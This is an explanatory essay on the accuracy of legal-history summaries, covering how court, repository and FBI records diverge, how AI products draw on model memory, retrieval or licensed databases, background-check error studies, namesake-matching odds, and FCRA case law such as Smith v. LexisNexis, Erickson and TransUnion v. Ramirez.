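# Accuracy duties for AI systems that summarize people's legal histories

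## What is a legal history, and how does an AI system come to describe one?

A legal history is the collection of arrests, charges, convictions, civil suits, evictions and similar proceedings connected with a named person. In the United States, no single office keeps it. Police departments, prosecutors, courts, jails and probation offices each write their own records of the same events, and state agencies, the FBI, private companies and newspapers copy parts of them. *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022* (Goggins and DeBacco, 2024), based on responses from the officials who run the state criminal history files, reports that those files alone held 116.4 million subjects at the end of 2022. That total includes some people who have died and counts people with records in several states more than once.

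For a long time, the main users of these records were police officers, employers, landlords and the companies that served them. Now anyone can ask a chatbot or an AI search tool whether a named person has a conviction. The quality of the answer depends heavily on which copy of the record, if any, the system used.

### One case and its copies

Suppose police in Virginia arrest a woman on two charges, felony burglary and misdemeanor trespassing. The police department writes an arrest report and the jail writes a booking record. Officers send her fingerprints to the state repository, the central database of criminal histories that each state keeps, usually through its state police or public safety department. The repository forwards the arrest to the FBI. A local newspaper runs three sentences about a burglary arrest.

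The prosecutor then drops the burglary charge and pursues the trespassing charge. The woman pleads guilty, and the judge puts her on probation for a year. The legal term for an outcome such as dismissal, acquittal or conviction is a disposition. Her case now has two, a dismissal on the burglary charge and a conviction on the trespassing charge. The court has both in its file, and the probation office opens its own file. The newspaper prints nothing more about the case. The repository has neither outcome until the court sends them and a person or program attaches them to the right arrest.

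After she goes seven years without another offense, a Virginia law that took effect on July 1, 2026 automatically seals her conviction. A court or statute can seal a record, which closes it to the public, or expunge it, which means ordering it erased or treated as if it did not exist. Officials expected the Virginia law to seal more than 100,000 records of misdemeanors such as shoplifting and trespassing, according to *Many Virginians’ criminal convictions about to be sealed under ‘Clean Slate’ law* (Egitto, 2026). Fourteen states and Washington, D.C. have passed automatic sealing laws that meet the criteria of the Clean Slate Initiative, a campaign group, with Missouri joining in 2026 (*Clean Slate Gains Momentum Across the Country*).

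Sealing a record does not restrict every copy of it. The Virginia State Crime Commission explains that Virginia's agencies keep the sealed record and may share it with one another for official duties, and that the state's process does not affect the FBI's copy. Various court records may also stay public. The archived newspaper story will still describe a burglary arrest unless an editor changes it.

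### Why the copies diverge

The most common gap is an arrest with no recorded outcome. Goggins and DeBacco found that, on average, 73 percent of all arrests in state databases have a final disposition, but only 65 percent of arrests from the past five years do. The rate varies widely by state, from 98 percent in Iowa and 91 percent in Virginia to 23 percent in Massachusetts and 17 percent in Mississippi.

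Even these percentages overstate how complete the records are. Thirty states count an arrest as complete once they can link any final disposition to it, while 19 require a disposition for every charge. In a state with the looser rule, the Virginia woman's trespassing conviction would make her arrest count as complete, even if the record didn't show that the prosecutor had dropped the burglary charge.

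Outcomes go missing for administrative reasons. Twenty-seven states told Goggins and DeBacco that they had backlogs, which totaled more than 4.2 million court dispositions not yet entered. In 22 states, at least a tenth of the dispositions received matched no specific arrest on file. This is probably partly because police cite and release some people without fingerprinting them, which 16 states allow for all offenses, including felonies. When the court later reports an outcome, the repository may have no arrest entry to attach it to. Mississippi attributed its low figures to untrained court clerks, staff turnover, illegible handwriting and court computers with no link to the repository.

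The FBI's records are one step further removed from the courts. Its national index covers more than 104 million records, of which the states maintain 73 percent and the FBI the rest. A person who requests their own file from the FBI gets a list drawn from fingerprint submissions, with the disposition of each arrest "if known". The list may lack outcomes, and even arrests, that only a state has on file. Under the federal rule in FindLaw's *Responsibility for accuracy, completeness, currency, and integrity*, agencies should submit dispositions within 120 days. The FBI cannot change an entry until the agency that owns the information tells it to.

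Court records are also copied into private databases, which background-check companies use to prepare the reports they sell on people's legal histories. These companies have many courts to cover. *Market Snapshot* (2019), a study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, counts more than 13,000 state courts of record, each with its own practices. Some companies send "runners" to read files at the courthouse. Others search private databases, including one whose owner advertised that it held more than 600 million criminal records. Upturn's *Comments to the CFPB on data brokers* says that companies buy this material in bulk, often through intermediaries, or scrape it from public websites, and that they may refresh it only sporadically. If a company updates its database less often than the court updates its own, it can go on reporting a case after the court has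 dismissed or expunged it.

It also matters which agency the company copied from. The Markup's *When Zombie Data Costs You a Home* (2020) describes Brian Miller, who applied for an apartment after a court expunged three of his old felony convictions. The screening report listed all three, along with 26 more felonies. According to Miller's lawsuit, the company had taken its data from the Arizona prison system's inmate lookup site, and the 26 extra entries were prison disciplinary infractions. The court's expungement had not changed the prison website, and the person or software that processed the data apparently mistook rule violations for crimes.

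Some courts send changes to those who hold copies of their records. Since 2010 Pennsylvania's court administration has sold data brokers its centralized records with free weekly updates, including expungements. The contract requires buyers to apply the updates, and the office audits them at random and cuts off those that don't comply. A legal aid attorney in Philadelphia told The Markup that he saw few expunged or sealed cases on private reports as a result, though Pennsylvania started with unusually centralized data. North Carolina's court administration office supplies daily files that include the numbers of cases buyers must delete. NCAOC's *RPA Criminal Extracts* describes one of the office's products, which contains no charges. The buyer uses it to find a person's case numbers, then looks up each case in the live court system. This design is sensible because the part of the record most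 likely to change stays in the court's system.

Virginia's new law is similar. Screening companies must register with the state police to receive sealing orders, must pay $30,000 a year for access, and must delete records they know to be sealed, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Virginia's New Business Screening Services Program* (2026). The Code of Virginia also requires them to acknowledge every sealing notice they receive. All of these arrangements depend on a list of who has a copy, and nobody keeps such a list for pages on the open web.

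Official records can also lag behind the law. Connecticut's automatic erasures ran years late, and the state cleared the backlog only in 2026, after erasing the records of about 170,000 eligible people, according to Ingram (2026), in *After delays, CT clears Clean Slate criminal erasure backlog*. Until then, even an exact copy of an official file could contain a record that the state was legally required to have erased.

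A record also has to be matched to the right person. State repositories tie most entries to fingerprints. Background-check companies generally rely on names, dates of birth and similar details, which different people can share. Goggins and DeBacco call this method of identification unreliable. A namesake error occurs when one person's record is attached to someone else with the same or a similar name. Courts have removed birth dates and parts of Social Security numbers from public files to protect privacy, which makes these errors harder to avoid. The screening industry complains about this, with some justification.

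### Civil suits and evictions

Civil cases produce less detailed records. One party files a complaint against another, and the case ends in a judgment, a settlement or a dismissal. No one takes fingerprints, so the record identifies people only by name and perhaps address. A landlord's filing creates an eviction record whether the tenant later loses, wins or pays the rent the next morning. These records can be unclear or wrong in the court's own data, before any company copies them. CFPB's *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* (2022) cites a study of 3.6 million eviction court records, which classed 22 percent of state eviction cases as ambiguous or false.

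### Three ways an AI product can answer

Suppose someone types the Virginia woman's name into an AI product and asks, "Has this person been convicted of anything?" The product relies on a language model, a program trained on a vast body of writing to produce text. The company that trains the model is its developer, and the company that puts it into a product is the deployer. One company may be both. The product can answer from what the model learned in training, from web pages it fetches, or from a licensed database of records.

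Model memory is what a language model can state from its training alone. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it predicts text well, but it doesn't give the model a set of documents to check. A model may well describe a famous trial correctly, because thousands of articles described it. There may have been only one short article, or none, about a private person's trespassing plea, and the model can still produce a fluent sentence about it that is wrong. If a court overturns a conviction or seals a record after the developer collected the training text, the model's memory cannot include the change. The training text may also describe several people with the same name, with nothing to distinguish them.

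Retrieval means searching for documents when the user asks a question and giving their text to the model, which writes a summary from them, often with links. The summary can include a verdict from the day before, and any links give the reader a way to check it. But the search covers only pages that the product can reach. Some courts put criminal files online for anyone, some confine them to terminals at the courthouse, and some give remote access only to attorneys, as the CFPB found in its 2019 study. Courts that publish online may warn that the online version is not the official record. For the Virginia woman, the search will most likely find the newspaper story. A model could summarize that story faithfully and leave the reader believing that she faces, or faced, a burglary case, with no mention of the result.

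A product that uses a licensed records database sends identifying details to a data supplier and receives structured entries listing the court, case number, charge, date, and disposition. The model then puts these into sentences. This route offers the best chance of telling namesakes apart, provided the user supplies more than a name, and the case number lets someone check the entry with the court. But anything missing from the supplier's copy will also be missing from the summary. National private databases, for instance, typically leave out federal court cases, which are kept in a separate system. The model can also misstate a correct entry, such as by changing "charged with" to "convicted of".

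A single product may mix these routes, and the user often cannot tell which one produced a given sentence. None of the routes can establish that a person has no convictions. A search that finds nothing may have omitted the right court, used the wrong spelling of the name or missed a sealed case. A system can therefore support the claim that no conviction appeared in its sources, but almost never the claim that a person has no criminal record. When the evidence does not settle the question, the system can abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the matter is unsettled.

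### Accuracy, completeness and correction

People who complain about a wrong answer may be complaining about quite different failures, and it helps to keep three duties apart.

A statement is accurate if it is true of the person it names. "She was convicted of burglary" is inaccurate if the conviction never happened or if it was someone else's. A statement is complete if it includes the outcome and current status of the case. "Police arrested her for burglary" can be accurate but is badly incomplete, because it gives neither. Correction concerns whether anyone checks a complaint, how quickly they do so, and whether the corrected version reaches those who already have the wrong one.

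US law has made these distinctions for government records since the 1970s. The federal regulation *Preparation and submission of a Criminal History Record Information Plan*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), defines a complete repository record as one that shows any in-state disposition within 90 days, and accuracy, separately, as the absence of erroneous information. It also gives individuals the right to review and challenge their records. An agency that corrects a record must notify the criminal justice agencies that received it and, on request, tell the person which other agencies have the data. Judging by the survey figures above, many states don't meet the 90-day standard. Separating the duties is still useful because a system can meet one and fail another. For example, a chatbot company might fix a false answer within an hour of a complaint but have no way to reach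 the landlord who read it the day before.

The consumer reporting industry already has all three duties. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970, after consumers had complained of mistaken identity and of reports that mentioned a lawsuit but left out how it ended, according to EPIC's *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*. The Act governs companies that sell reports on people for decisions about credit, jobs, housing and insurance. Under the Act, a background-check company is a "consumer reporting agency" and its background report is a "consumer report". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains that such a company must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". The company is therefore answerable for careless methods, but not for every error. When it puts public records into a report for an employer, it must either notify the person or keep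 strict procedures to ensure that the records are complete and up to date. When someone disputes an item, it must investigate. These duties apply to the business of supplying reports to others, so an employer who looks up an applicant without hiring such a company may fall outside the Act.

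## How often are commercial background checks wrong, and why?

The exact error rate of commercial background checks is unknown, as Ariel Nelson acknowledged to Maryland legislators in *Written Testimony of Ariel Nelson* (2022). Nelson, a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, was urging them to pass stricter rules. The industry is hard to survey because it is large and its companies don't need licenses. An industry analysis put the number of screening companies at 1,954 in 2019, and three of the largest produced 56 million checks in a single year. The available evidence consists of one small academic comparison, some dispute counts revealed in lawsuits, and surveys of the government files behind the reports.

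### A comparison in New Jersey

The most direct measurement comes from a 2024 study in *Criminology* by sociologist Sarah Lageson and criminologist Robert Stewart. They started with the rap sheets of 101 people in New Jersey, which are official reports from the state's fingerprint-based files. They then obtained two commercial reports on each person, according to the University of Maryland's *CCJS Assistant Prof. Robert Stewart's latest in Criminology*. One came from an FCRA-regulated background-check company, and the other from an unregulated "people search" data provider. They also interviewed participants.

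Lageson and Stewart counted a false positive when a commercial report listed a charge the person did not have, and a false negative when it left out one the person did have. On the regulated check, 60 percent of participants had at least one false positive and 90 percent had at least one false negative. On the unregulated check, the figures were 50 percent and 92 percent. Lageson and Stewart traced the false negatives to mismatched data and the false positives to incorrect data. They treated missing dispositions, which made records incomplete and misleading, as a separate problem.

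The Appeal's *Background Check Industry Profits Off ‘Digital Punishment,’ Despite Flawed Data* reports, from a draft of the paper, that all three sources agreed on the correct history only 8 percent of the time, and that the false positives included 113 weapon charges and 14 charges of murder or manslaughter. These counts don't show how many people were affected, because one bad match can bring in a stranger's entire record. One participant, who had two drug convictions from decades ago, had once used an alias similar to one used by a man with a very long record. That man's charges, including attempted murder, ended up on the participant's reports.

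The 60 percent figure for false accusations can't be generalized to all background reports. A false negative means the report omitted a real charge, so at least nine in ten participants had a record, while most job applicants probably don't. The study also counted people with at least one error, and someone with thirty charges has many more chances of an error than someone with one. Even if the 101 people had been a random sample, the figure would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The researchers tested only one vendor of each kind, in one state.

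New Jersey's official file is a fairly good standard to compare against. Goggins and DeBacco report that it has outcomes for 91 percent of arrests, and 96 percent of those from the past five years. But it can't be used to check charges from other states, and official files can be wrong too. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, cites a 2015 newspaper investigation that found thousands of convictions missing from Ohio's state database. A commercial report that correctly listed one of those convictions could appear to contain a false positive when compared with the state's file.

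Some of the false negatives may also have been lawful, since the FCRA bars companies from reporting certain outdated information. This probably doesn't explain all of them, because the unregulated check left out charges for about as many people. The study is strong evidence that these checks are often wrong for people with records, but only weak evidence about applicants in general.

### Disputes and complaints

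Dispute counts suggest a much lower error rate. From 2010 to 2013, First Advantage, one of the largest screening companies, prepared 3.5 million reports. People disputed 17,431 of them, or about one in 200, and the company revised 14,346. In 13,346 of the revised reports, the person had complained that a record belonged to someone else. Nelson takes these figures from a court decision. According to another decision, people disputed sex-offender labels 3,726 times in a five-year period, and the company decided to remove the label in 3,594 of those cases.

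When people disputed a report, they were usually right, and the usual problem was a wrong match. But the share of reports that the company revised, about 0.4 percent, is closer to a minimum than to an error rate. Some applicants never see their report. At a 2019 workshop, transcribed in the FTC's *Accuracy in Consumer Reporting*, the Philadelphia legal aid lawyer Jamie Gullen said that employers often fail to give people copies. Other applicants don't know that they can dispute a report, or get the job anyway and don't bother. Hardly anyone will complain that a report left out a conviction. Even at that rate, the three large companies' 56 million checks would produce about 230,000 revised reports a year.

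Low dispute counts can mislead, as FBI figures show. In a letter to two senators, the FBI (2015) reported 980 requests for corrections in 2014, about half of which led to updates. It had provided more than 30 million checks that year for employment, licensing and other purposes outside criminal justice, or about 30,000 checks for every request. Fingerprints probably prevent many of the wrong matches that people dispute at private companies. However, the senators' letter cited audit findings that states generally did not tell applicants enough about how to correct their records, so many people with errors may never have requested a correction.

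Complaints to regulators also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they come only from people who chose to write in. Renters have told the CFPB that they lost housing because of inaccurate reports, which confirms that the problem exists. Random audits would be better evidence. The screening industry's trade association requires them every quarter from companies it accredits, according to a company owner at the FTC workshop.

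### Gaps in the official files

Arrests with no recorded outcome are slowly becoming rarer in the state files. SEARCH, the consortium that surveys those files, found that the share of arrests with a final outcome rose on average from 69 percent in 2020 to 73 percent in 2022. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that ten states had outcomes for half or fewer of their arrests in 2012. In the 2022 survey, five states did: Alabama, Colorado, Louisiana, Massachusetts and Mississippi.

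Claims about the FBI's files need more caution. The Appeal cites two reports to say that 50 to 80 percent of FBI records are at least partly inaccurate or incomplete. FBI officials told the GAO that a well-known 50 percent figure, from a 2006 Attorney General's report, reflects a misunderstanding. Some states send the FBI their arrests but keep the outcomes, which the FBI gets from the state when it runs a check. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply when the state has no outcome either. The FBI also told the senators that its audits did not measure how many state records lacked dispositions. NELP, a workers' advocacy group, estimated in 2015 that omissions in FBI records seriously harm the job prospects of 600,000 workers a year. That estimate is hard to assess without better data on the omissions.

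When an arrest record doesn't show the outcome of the case, an applicant can lose a job even if nobody mistakes the arrest for a conviction, because the employer may hire someone else rather than wait for the check. State officials told the GAO that a check takes a day or two when the records are complete, but researching an incomplete record can take months.

### How a report picks up the wrong person's record

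An employer or landlord sends the screening company an applicant's name, date of birth and sometimes other details. The company searches for court records with similar details. Those records typically contain a name and a full or partial birth date, sometimes an address, and rarely part of a Social Security number. The company's software can compare only the details that appear in both the request and the court record, and the company must decide how closely they must match.

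A background check company that accepts a match on a partial name or birth year will attach strangers' records to applicants, but one that requires an exact match will miss real records whenever a clerk has misspelled a name or swapped two digits of a birth date. Eviction files are worse, because the landlord supplies the spelling of the tenant's name. Fingerprints would remove this tradeoff, but courts don't give them to background check companies.

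A hypothetical example shows how much the details matter. Suppose 40,000 adults share a first and last name, and their birth dates are spread evenly across 60 years. That period has about 21,915 days, so each person shares a full birth date with an average of about 1.8 others (39,999 ÷ 21,915). The last column of the table assumes that one in four adults has a criminal record, the lower of two figures a housing lawyer gave at the FTC workshop.

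| Details that match | Other people expected | Of those, people with a record |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 39,999 | about 10,000 |
| Name and birth year | about 670 | about 170 |
| Name, birth month and birth year | about 56 | about 14 |
| Name and full birth date | about 1.8 | about 0.46 |

Under these assumptions, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one other person shares the name and full birth date, and a 37 percent chance that at least one such person has a record. Real birth dates among people with the same name are less evenly spread, because first names go in and out of fashion, so shared birth dates are more likely. The top row applies when someone types only a name into a chatbot.

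The risk falls quickly for rarer names and narrower searches. If only 400 adults share the name, the expected number with the same full birth date drops to about 0.02. The number is the same if 40,000 adults share the name but the company searches only one county, where 1 percent of them live. A nationwide database search is therefore much more likely than a search at one courthouse to find a namesake with the same birth date. At the workshop, Melissa Sorensen, who ran the industry's trade association, said that a full name with a middle name and birth date leaves a very small percentage of the population. That is true, but in a large country that percentage can still be two or three people.

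Companies can reduce these errors with information they already have, for example by rejecting a match when the applicant is a woman and the record describes a man. Matt Visser, who ran a screening company, said his firm used a score based on census data to flag common names for different treatment. But he and others complained that nobody had told them where to draw the line. Some companies also repeat errors they have already corrected. Gullen described a client whose report included his brother's record. The company corrected the report, then made the same mistake a month later in a report to a different employer.

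Background check companies have limited market incentive to be careful. Andrew Stivers, an FTC economist speaking for himself, argued that employers and landlords use these reports mainly to avoid bad candidates and worry less about turning away good ones, so they are likely to give too little weight to the harm from false positives. Terry Clemans, who led another industry association, replied in effect that companies face liability for both kinds of error. I find Stivers's argument more persuasive for ordinary jobs and apartments, because the rejected applicant bears most of the harm and the employer or landlord may never learn of the mistake.

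### How the right person's record goes wrong

A company can find the right person and still report the case badly, for example by reporting a charge without its outcome. The NCSC, a research organization for state courts, calls matching dispositions (case outcomes) to the right arrests a significant challenge. In 11 states, at least a quarter of the dispositions received match no specific arrest on file, according to Goggins and DeBacco. Some states put these in a "suspense file" for investigation, but 11 states told the survey that they take no further action after doing so.

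Many states also restrict private companies' access to rap sheets. The CDIA (2015), an industry trade association, quotes the GAO's finding that this makes complete and accurate records harder to obtain. Lageson told The Appeal that companies buy cheap data instead, much of it from before any conviction. Even a recent copy of a court's data can be misleading. Gullen had a client who lost a place in a federal job training program because his report showed an open adult felony case. A judge had sent the case to juvenile court, which had already decided it. The error was in the source data, but a call to the court would have revealed it.

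Stale bulk data can make a dismissed case look like a pending one. Visser's firm avoided this by using national databases only to find out where to look. It then checked the best source, often by sending someone to the courthouse, and reported only what it found there. This costs more and takes longer, and many companies skip it.

A background check can show one offense as two when the company receives the same case from two suppliers, or under two case numbers, and its software doesn't recognize the duplicate. This happened to Sarah Taylor, whose single weapons conviction appeared as two violent felonies on a report by Inflection Risk Solutions.

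Her husband Tony's report had a different mistake. He had carried a licensed, holstered handgun into Minneapolis City Hall without knowing that the building contained a courthouse. He pleaded guilty under a deal that reduced the offense to a misdemeanor once he completed three years of probation, which he did. In 2020, the company reported the offense as a violent felony, and Airbnb banned him. To report it correctly, the company would have had to read both the offense and its later reduction. When software translates an offense code wrongly, it can repeat the mistake for everyone with that code. The Taylors' lawsuit ended in a $4 million settlement covering nearly 40,000 people affected by the company's inaccurate reporting.

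Offense codes are difficult to interpret because each state has its own. Pennsylvania, for example, has "summary offenses", which are comparable to traffic tickets, and employers there aren't allowed to consider them. Gullen said that background check companies often misreport them as misdemeanors or felonies. *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, a more recent paper from 2025, uses reports that one employer bought from a private service. The reports gave no offense dates, described offenses in free text, and often didn't state whether an offense was a felony or a misdemeanor, so the researchers had to classify the offenses by hand.

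Dates cause trouble even when a report includes them. A person might commit a crime in 2013, be arrested in 2014, plead guilty in 2015 and leave prison in 2016. If a landlord rejects anyone with a felony from the past ten years, an application in 2025 could pass or fail depending on which of those dates the screening company used.

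## What must a US background-check company do to be accurate?

The main accuracy rule in the Fair Credit Reporting Act is a single sentence in section 1681e(b) of the U.S. Code (*Compliance procedures*). It requires a consumer reporting agency to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" whenever it prepares a report on someone. The rule does not mention birth dates, middle names, or how often a company should update its database. Congress left those details to judges, juries and regulators, who have worked out some of them, mostly in cases about people who share a name.

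### What the statute requires

Section 1681e(b) regulates methods, so a false report does not always violate it. In *Erickson v. First Advantage Background Services Corp* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, explained that a person must first show that the report was inaccurate and that it harmed them. If the report was accurate, the court does not ask whether the procedures were reasonable, so careless methods alone don't give anyone a claim.

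Section 1681k of the U.S. Code, *Public record information for employment purposes* (2024), requires companies that send reports to employers to either notify the person or keep strict procedures. This requirement covers only public records that are likely to hurt the person's chances of getting a job. The notice must go out when the company sends the report and must name the employer receiving it. The strict procedures must aim to keep the records complete and up to date.

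A report's entry for an arrest, charge, conviction or lawsuit is up to date if it gives the item's public record status at the time of the report. Suppose a company copies the Virginia woman's case from the court in March, the prosecutor drops the burglary charge in April, and the company sells a report in May that shows the charge as pending. The entry was true in March but is out of date under section 1681k. But because the test refers to the public record, a company that accurately repeats a court's mistake has probably met it.

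This choice weakens section 1681k, because a company that sends the notice does not have to maintain strict procedures, and the employer may read the report before the applicant sees the notice. Section 1681e(b) applies whichever option the company chooses, and it is the only one of the two sections that protects tenants.

Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance* and the section after it, the amount a company owes depends on whether its violation was negligent or willful. A negligent company owes the person's actual damages, such as lost wages, plus legal costs and attorney's fees. If the violation was willful, the person can instead collect between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and the court can add punitive damages with no statutory maximum. People must sue within two years of discovering the violation and within five years of the violation itself.

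The $100 minimum matters most in class actions. For 40,000 people it totals $4 million, before any punitive damages. The Taylors' settlement with Inflection Risk Solutions came to about $100 a person, before any deductions.

The Act also limits some older kinds of lawsuit against companies, namely defamation, invasion of privacy and negligence (Section 1681h(e), in the U.S. Code's *Conditions and form of disclosure to consumers*, 2024). The limit applies to suits over information revealed through certain disclosures, such as the copy of a file that a company must give the person on request, or what an employer shows an applicant after rejecting them because of a report. It does not apply if the company furnished false information with malice or with willful intent to injure the person. The Second Circuit's *Marekh v. Equifax* (2001) describes the section more broadly, as requiring proof of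 malice or intent in any such suit over information in credit reports. The statute's wording is narrower, but the difference may not help many people, since most of them would learn of an error through these disclosures. The protection also covers employers, landlords and data suppliers, but not companies that have no part in this reporting system.

### When a name and a birth date are not enough

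David Alan Smith had to reapply for his job as a delivery driver after his employer sold its business to Great Lakes Wine and Spirits. Great Lakes ordered a criminal check from LexisNexis and supplied Smith's date of birth but not his middle name. According to midpage's *David Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Solutions* (2016), LexisNexis required only a first name, last name and birth date to declare a match, and the criminal records had no Social Security numbers. The search returned David Oscar Smith's fraud conviction, and Great Lakes withdrew its offer. Smith disputed the report, LexisNexis corrected it, and he started work six weeks late.

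LexisNexis could easily have caught the mistake. According to Justia's *Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Sols., Inc* (2016), the company asked for a middle name but did not require one, and it did not compare the criminal record with a credit report that showed Smith's middle initial. A jury awarded Smith $75,000 for lost wages, emotional distress and harm to his reputation. It added $300,000 in punitive damages, according to Hapner Law (2016). Justia gives the punitive award as $150,000, presumably because the trial judge had reduced it before the appeal.

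In *David Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Solution* (2016), the Sixth Circuit upheld the finding of negligence but threw out the punitive damages because Smith had not shown that the violation was willful. The court's negligence analysis started with how common the name was. According to FordHarrison's *Sixth Circuit Upholds Jury Award of Compensatory Damages Against CRA*, about 125,000 people in the United States are named David Smith, and the jury could conclude that a reasonably prudent company would have required more identifying information, such as a middle name. LexisNexis's form already had a field for one, which counted against the company.

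Even a full birth date is weak evidence that a record belongs to a particular David Smith. If birth dates were spread evenly across 60 years, as in the earlier table, each of the 125,000 David Smiths would share his with five or six others. The decision lets a jury find a company careless for ignoring a middle name when the rest of the name is this common and the middle name is this easy to get. It does not require companies to collect a middle name for every applicant.

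In *Williams v. First Advantage*, a similar mistake cost the company far more. First Advantage attributed another man's criminal record to Richard Williams, and later did it again in a report to a second employer. In January 2020 the Eleventh Circuit upheld $250,000 in compensatory damages and cut punitive damages from $3.3 million to $1 million, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms 250k Compensatory Damages Award* (2020). The repetition probably explains much of the difference from Smith's case, since a company that has already confused two people has less excuse for confusing them again.

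### When a true report misleads

Companies sometimes report a weak match and label it as weak. The Eleventh Circuit considered this practice in Keith Erickson's case. Erickson, who was then named Keith Dodgson, applied to help coach his son's Little League team and gave the league his name, birth date, Social Security number and address. First Advantage searched its sex-offender records. For some states, including Pennsylvania, its database held only names and birth years, and its contract with Little League called for a name-only search in those states. The contract also required the league to check the state's website before deciding that a record belonged to an applicant.

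The search found a Keith Dodgson in Pennsylvania, Erickson's estranged father. The report explained that only the first and last names matched and that the record "may not belong to your subject". It directed Little League to Pennsylvania's website to compare photographs and other details. Erickson received a letter saying that he shared a name with a known criminal or registered sex offender. Humiliated, he decided not to coach. He and his wife changed the family's surname, which meant explaining why to his military chain of command. He also sued.

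The trial judge ruled for First Advantage before the jury could decide, and the Eleventh Circuit agreed. Some trial courts in the circuit had held that a report only had to be literally true, but the appeals court rejected that reading. It reasoned from dictionary definitions that "maximum possible accuracy" excludes misunderstandings as well as falsehoods. A report therefore fails if it is factually wrong or objectively likely to mislead the intended user. The court cited four other federal appeals courts with similar readings.

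Erickson still lost because the report's intended user, Little League, had asked for a name-only search and knew that it had to investigate any match. A reasonable reader in its position would have understood the report to mean that someone with Erickson's name was on the Pennsylvania register, which was true.

The judges added that their decision was "not a license to caveat one's way out of liability". A large headline that the fine print contradicts would still mislead, and a vague warning that a criminal history may not be 100 percent accurate would not excuse a misleading report. First Advantage's warning was more specific because it listed which details matched and what to check next, and it was written for a reader who already expected such matches.

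First Advantage had Erickson's full birth date, and its database had the birth years of Pennsylvania's registered offenders. Comparing the two would presumably have ruled out his father. Because the court found the report accurate, it never had to decide whether skipping that comparison was careless. A good label can therefore protect a company even when a simple check would have made the label unnecessary.

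### When carelessness becomes willful

In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court decided what counts as a willful violation. The dispute was about notices rather than accuracy. The Act requires insurers to notify customers whom they charge more because of a credit report. The case combined two proposed class actions against insurance companies, according to the Justice Department's *Safeco Ins. Co. of Am. v. Burr*. Safeco had sent no notices to new customers because it believed a first quote could not be an "increase" in anyone's rate.

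The Court held that a company violates the Act willfully if it does so knowingly or recklessly. Safeco had misread the Act, but not recklessly, because the wording was unclear and neither the appeals courts nor the FTC had issued guidance that ruled out its reading. This gives a company some room to interpret a vague rule in its own favor, and makes an earlier court ruling against the same practice very useful to the next person who sues.

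The credit bureau TransUnion, for example, issued terrorist alerts by comparing people's names with the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom US businesses may not deal. In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), the Third Circuit held that comparing names alone did not satisfy section 1681e(b). TransUnion's own files had contained information showing that the alert in that case was about someone else. The company then failed to update its matching adequately, according to the CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), and Sergio Ramirez sued over similar alerts. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit upheld a jury verdict against TransUnion, finding the violation willful because the correct reading of the Act should have been clear after *Cortez*.

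### Who can sue over a bad match

The Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) on standing, the requirement that anyone who sues in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury. It did not hold that TransUnion's matching was reasonable. TransUnion had sent businesses reports with alerts for 1,853 of the 8,185 members of Ramirez's class. For the other 6,332, the trial record showed only that the alert was in the company's files.

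The Court let only the 1,853 pursue the accuracy claim. It compared their injury to defamation, which requires that someone other than the target receive the statement. On this view, a false alert that stays in a database is like an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer. TransUnion argued that its alerts were literally true because they called people only potential matches. The Court replied that sending a business a report that labels someone a potential terrorist is close enough to defamation.

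This ruling was about injury, so it doesn't contradict *Erickson*, but the two cases show how much it matters who reads the report. Little League had agreed in advance to check each match, whereas the car dealer who saw Ramirez's alert refused to sell him a car.

*Fernandez v. RentGrow* (2024) made the injury harder to prove. RentGrow had sold a property manager a tenant report with an alert that Marco Fernandez was a possible match for a name on the same Treasury list. The Fourth Circuit threw out an order that had let him sue on behalf of a class, because he had no evidence that anyone at the property manager had read and understood the alert. The court reasoned that the alert could not have damaged his reputation if nobody had read and understood it.

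This makes sense if lawsuits are meant to compensate people for harm. It works less well as a check on careless methods, because a company may owe nothing or a great deal for the same bad match, depending on the landlord. It is also hard on applicants who never learn why a landlord turned them down. They may be able to sue in a state court with looser standing rules, since the Act allows suits in any court "of competent jurisdiction".

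### What regulators asked for

Courts decide these cases individually on their facts. Regulators have objected to a wider range of matching practices, first through enforcement actions. The CFPB lists several actions that it and the FTC brought against screening companies under section 1681e(b).

| Company | Year | What the agency objected to |
|---|---|---|
| InfoTrack | 2014 | Matching job applicants to a sex-offender registry by name alone |
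| General Information Services | 2015 | Letting employers leave out an applicant's middle name |
| RealPage | 2018 | Requiring an exact match only on the last name, with approximate matches on the first name, middle name and birth date |
| Sterling | 2019 | Matching on limited details, such as a name plus either a birth date or an address |

These descriptions come from the agencies' allegations and orders, so they carry less weight than a court's ruling after a trial. But they show that the agencies, like the Sixth Circuit before them, considered a name and birth date inadequate in some circumstances.

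The three national credit bureaus agreed to a firmer rule with more than thirty state attorneys general. From July 2017, any public record on a credit report had to include a name, an address, and a Social Security number or date of birth, and the bureaus had to refresh it at least every 90 days. By April 2018, they had stopped including civil judgments and tax liens, leaving bankruptcies as the only public records on their reports. Dropping the records was apparently easier for the bureaus than matching them properly. Other companies that sell reports kept including judgments and liens.

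In a 2021 opinion, the CFPB said that a company violates section 1681e(b) if it uses the weakest method, matching records by first and last name alone. The CFPB based this partly on the section's text, which requires accuracy about "the individual about whom the report relates", so reporting someone else's conviction is inaccurate even if the record is copied perfectly. It also cited Senator William Proxmire, who gave the confusion of two people with the same name as an example of inaccuracy when he introduced an early version of the Act in 1968.

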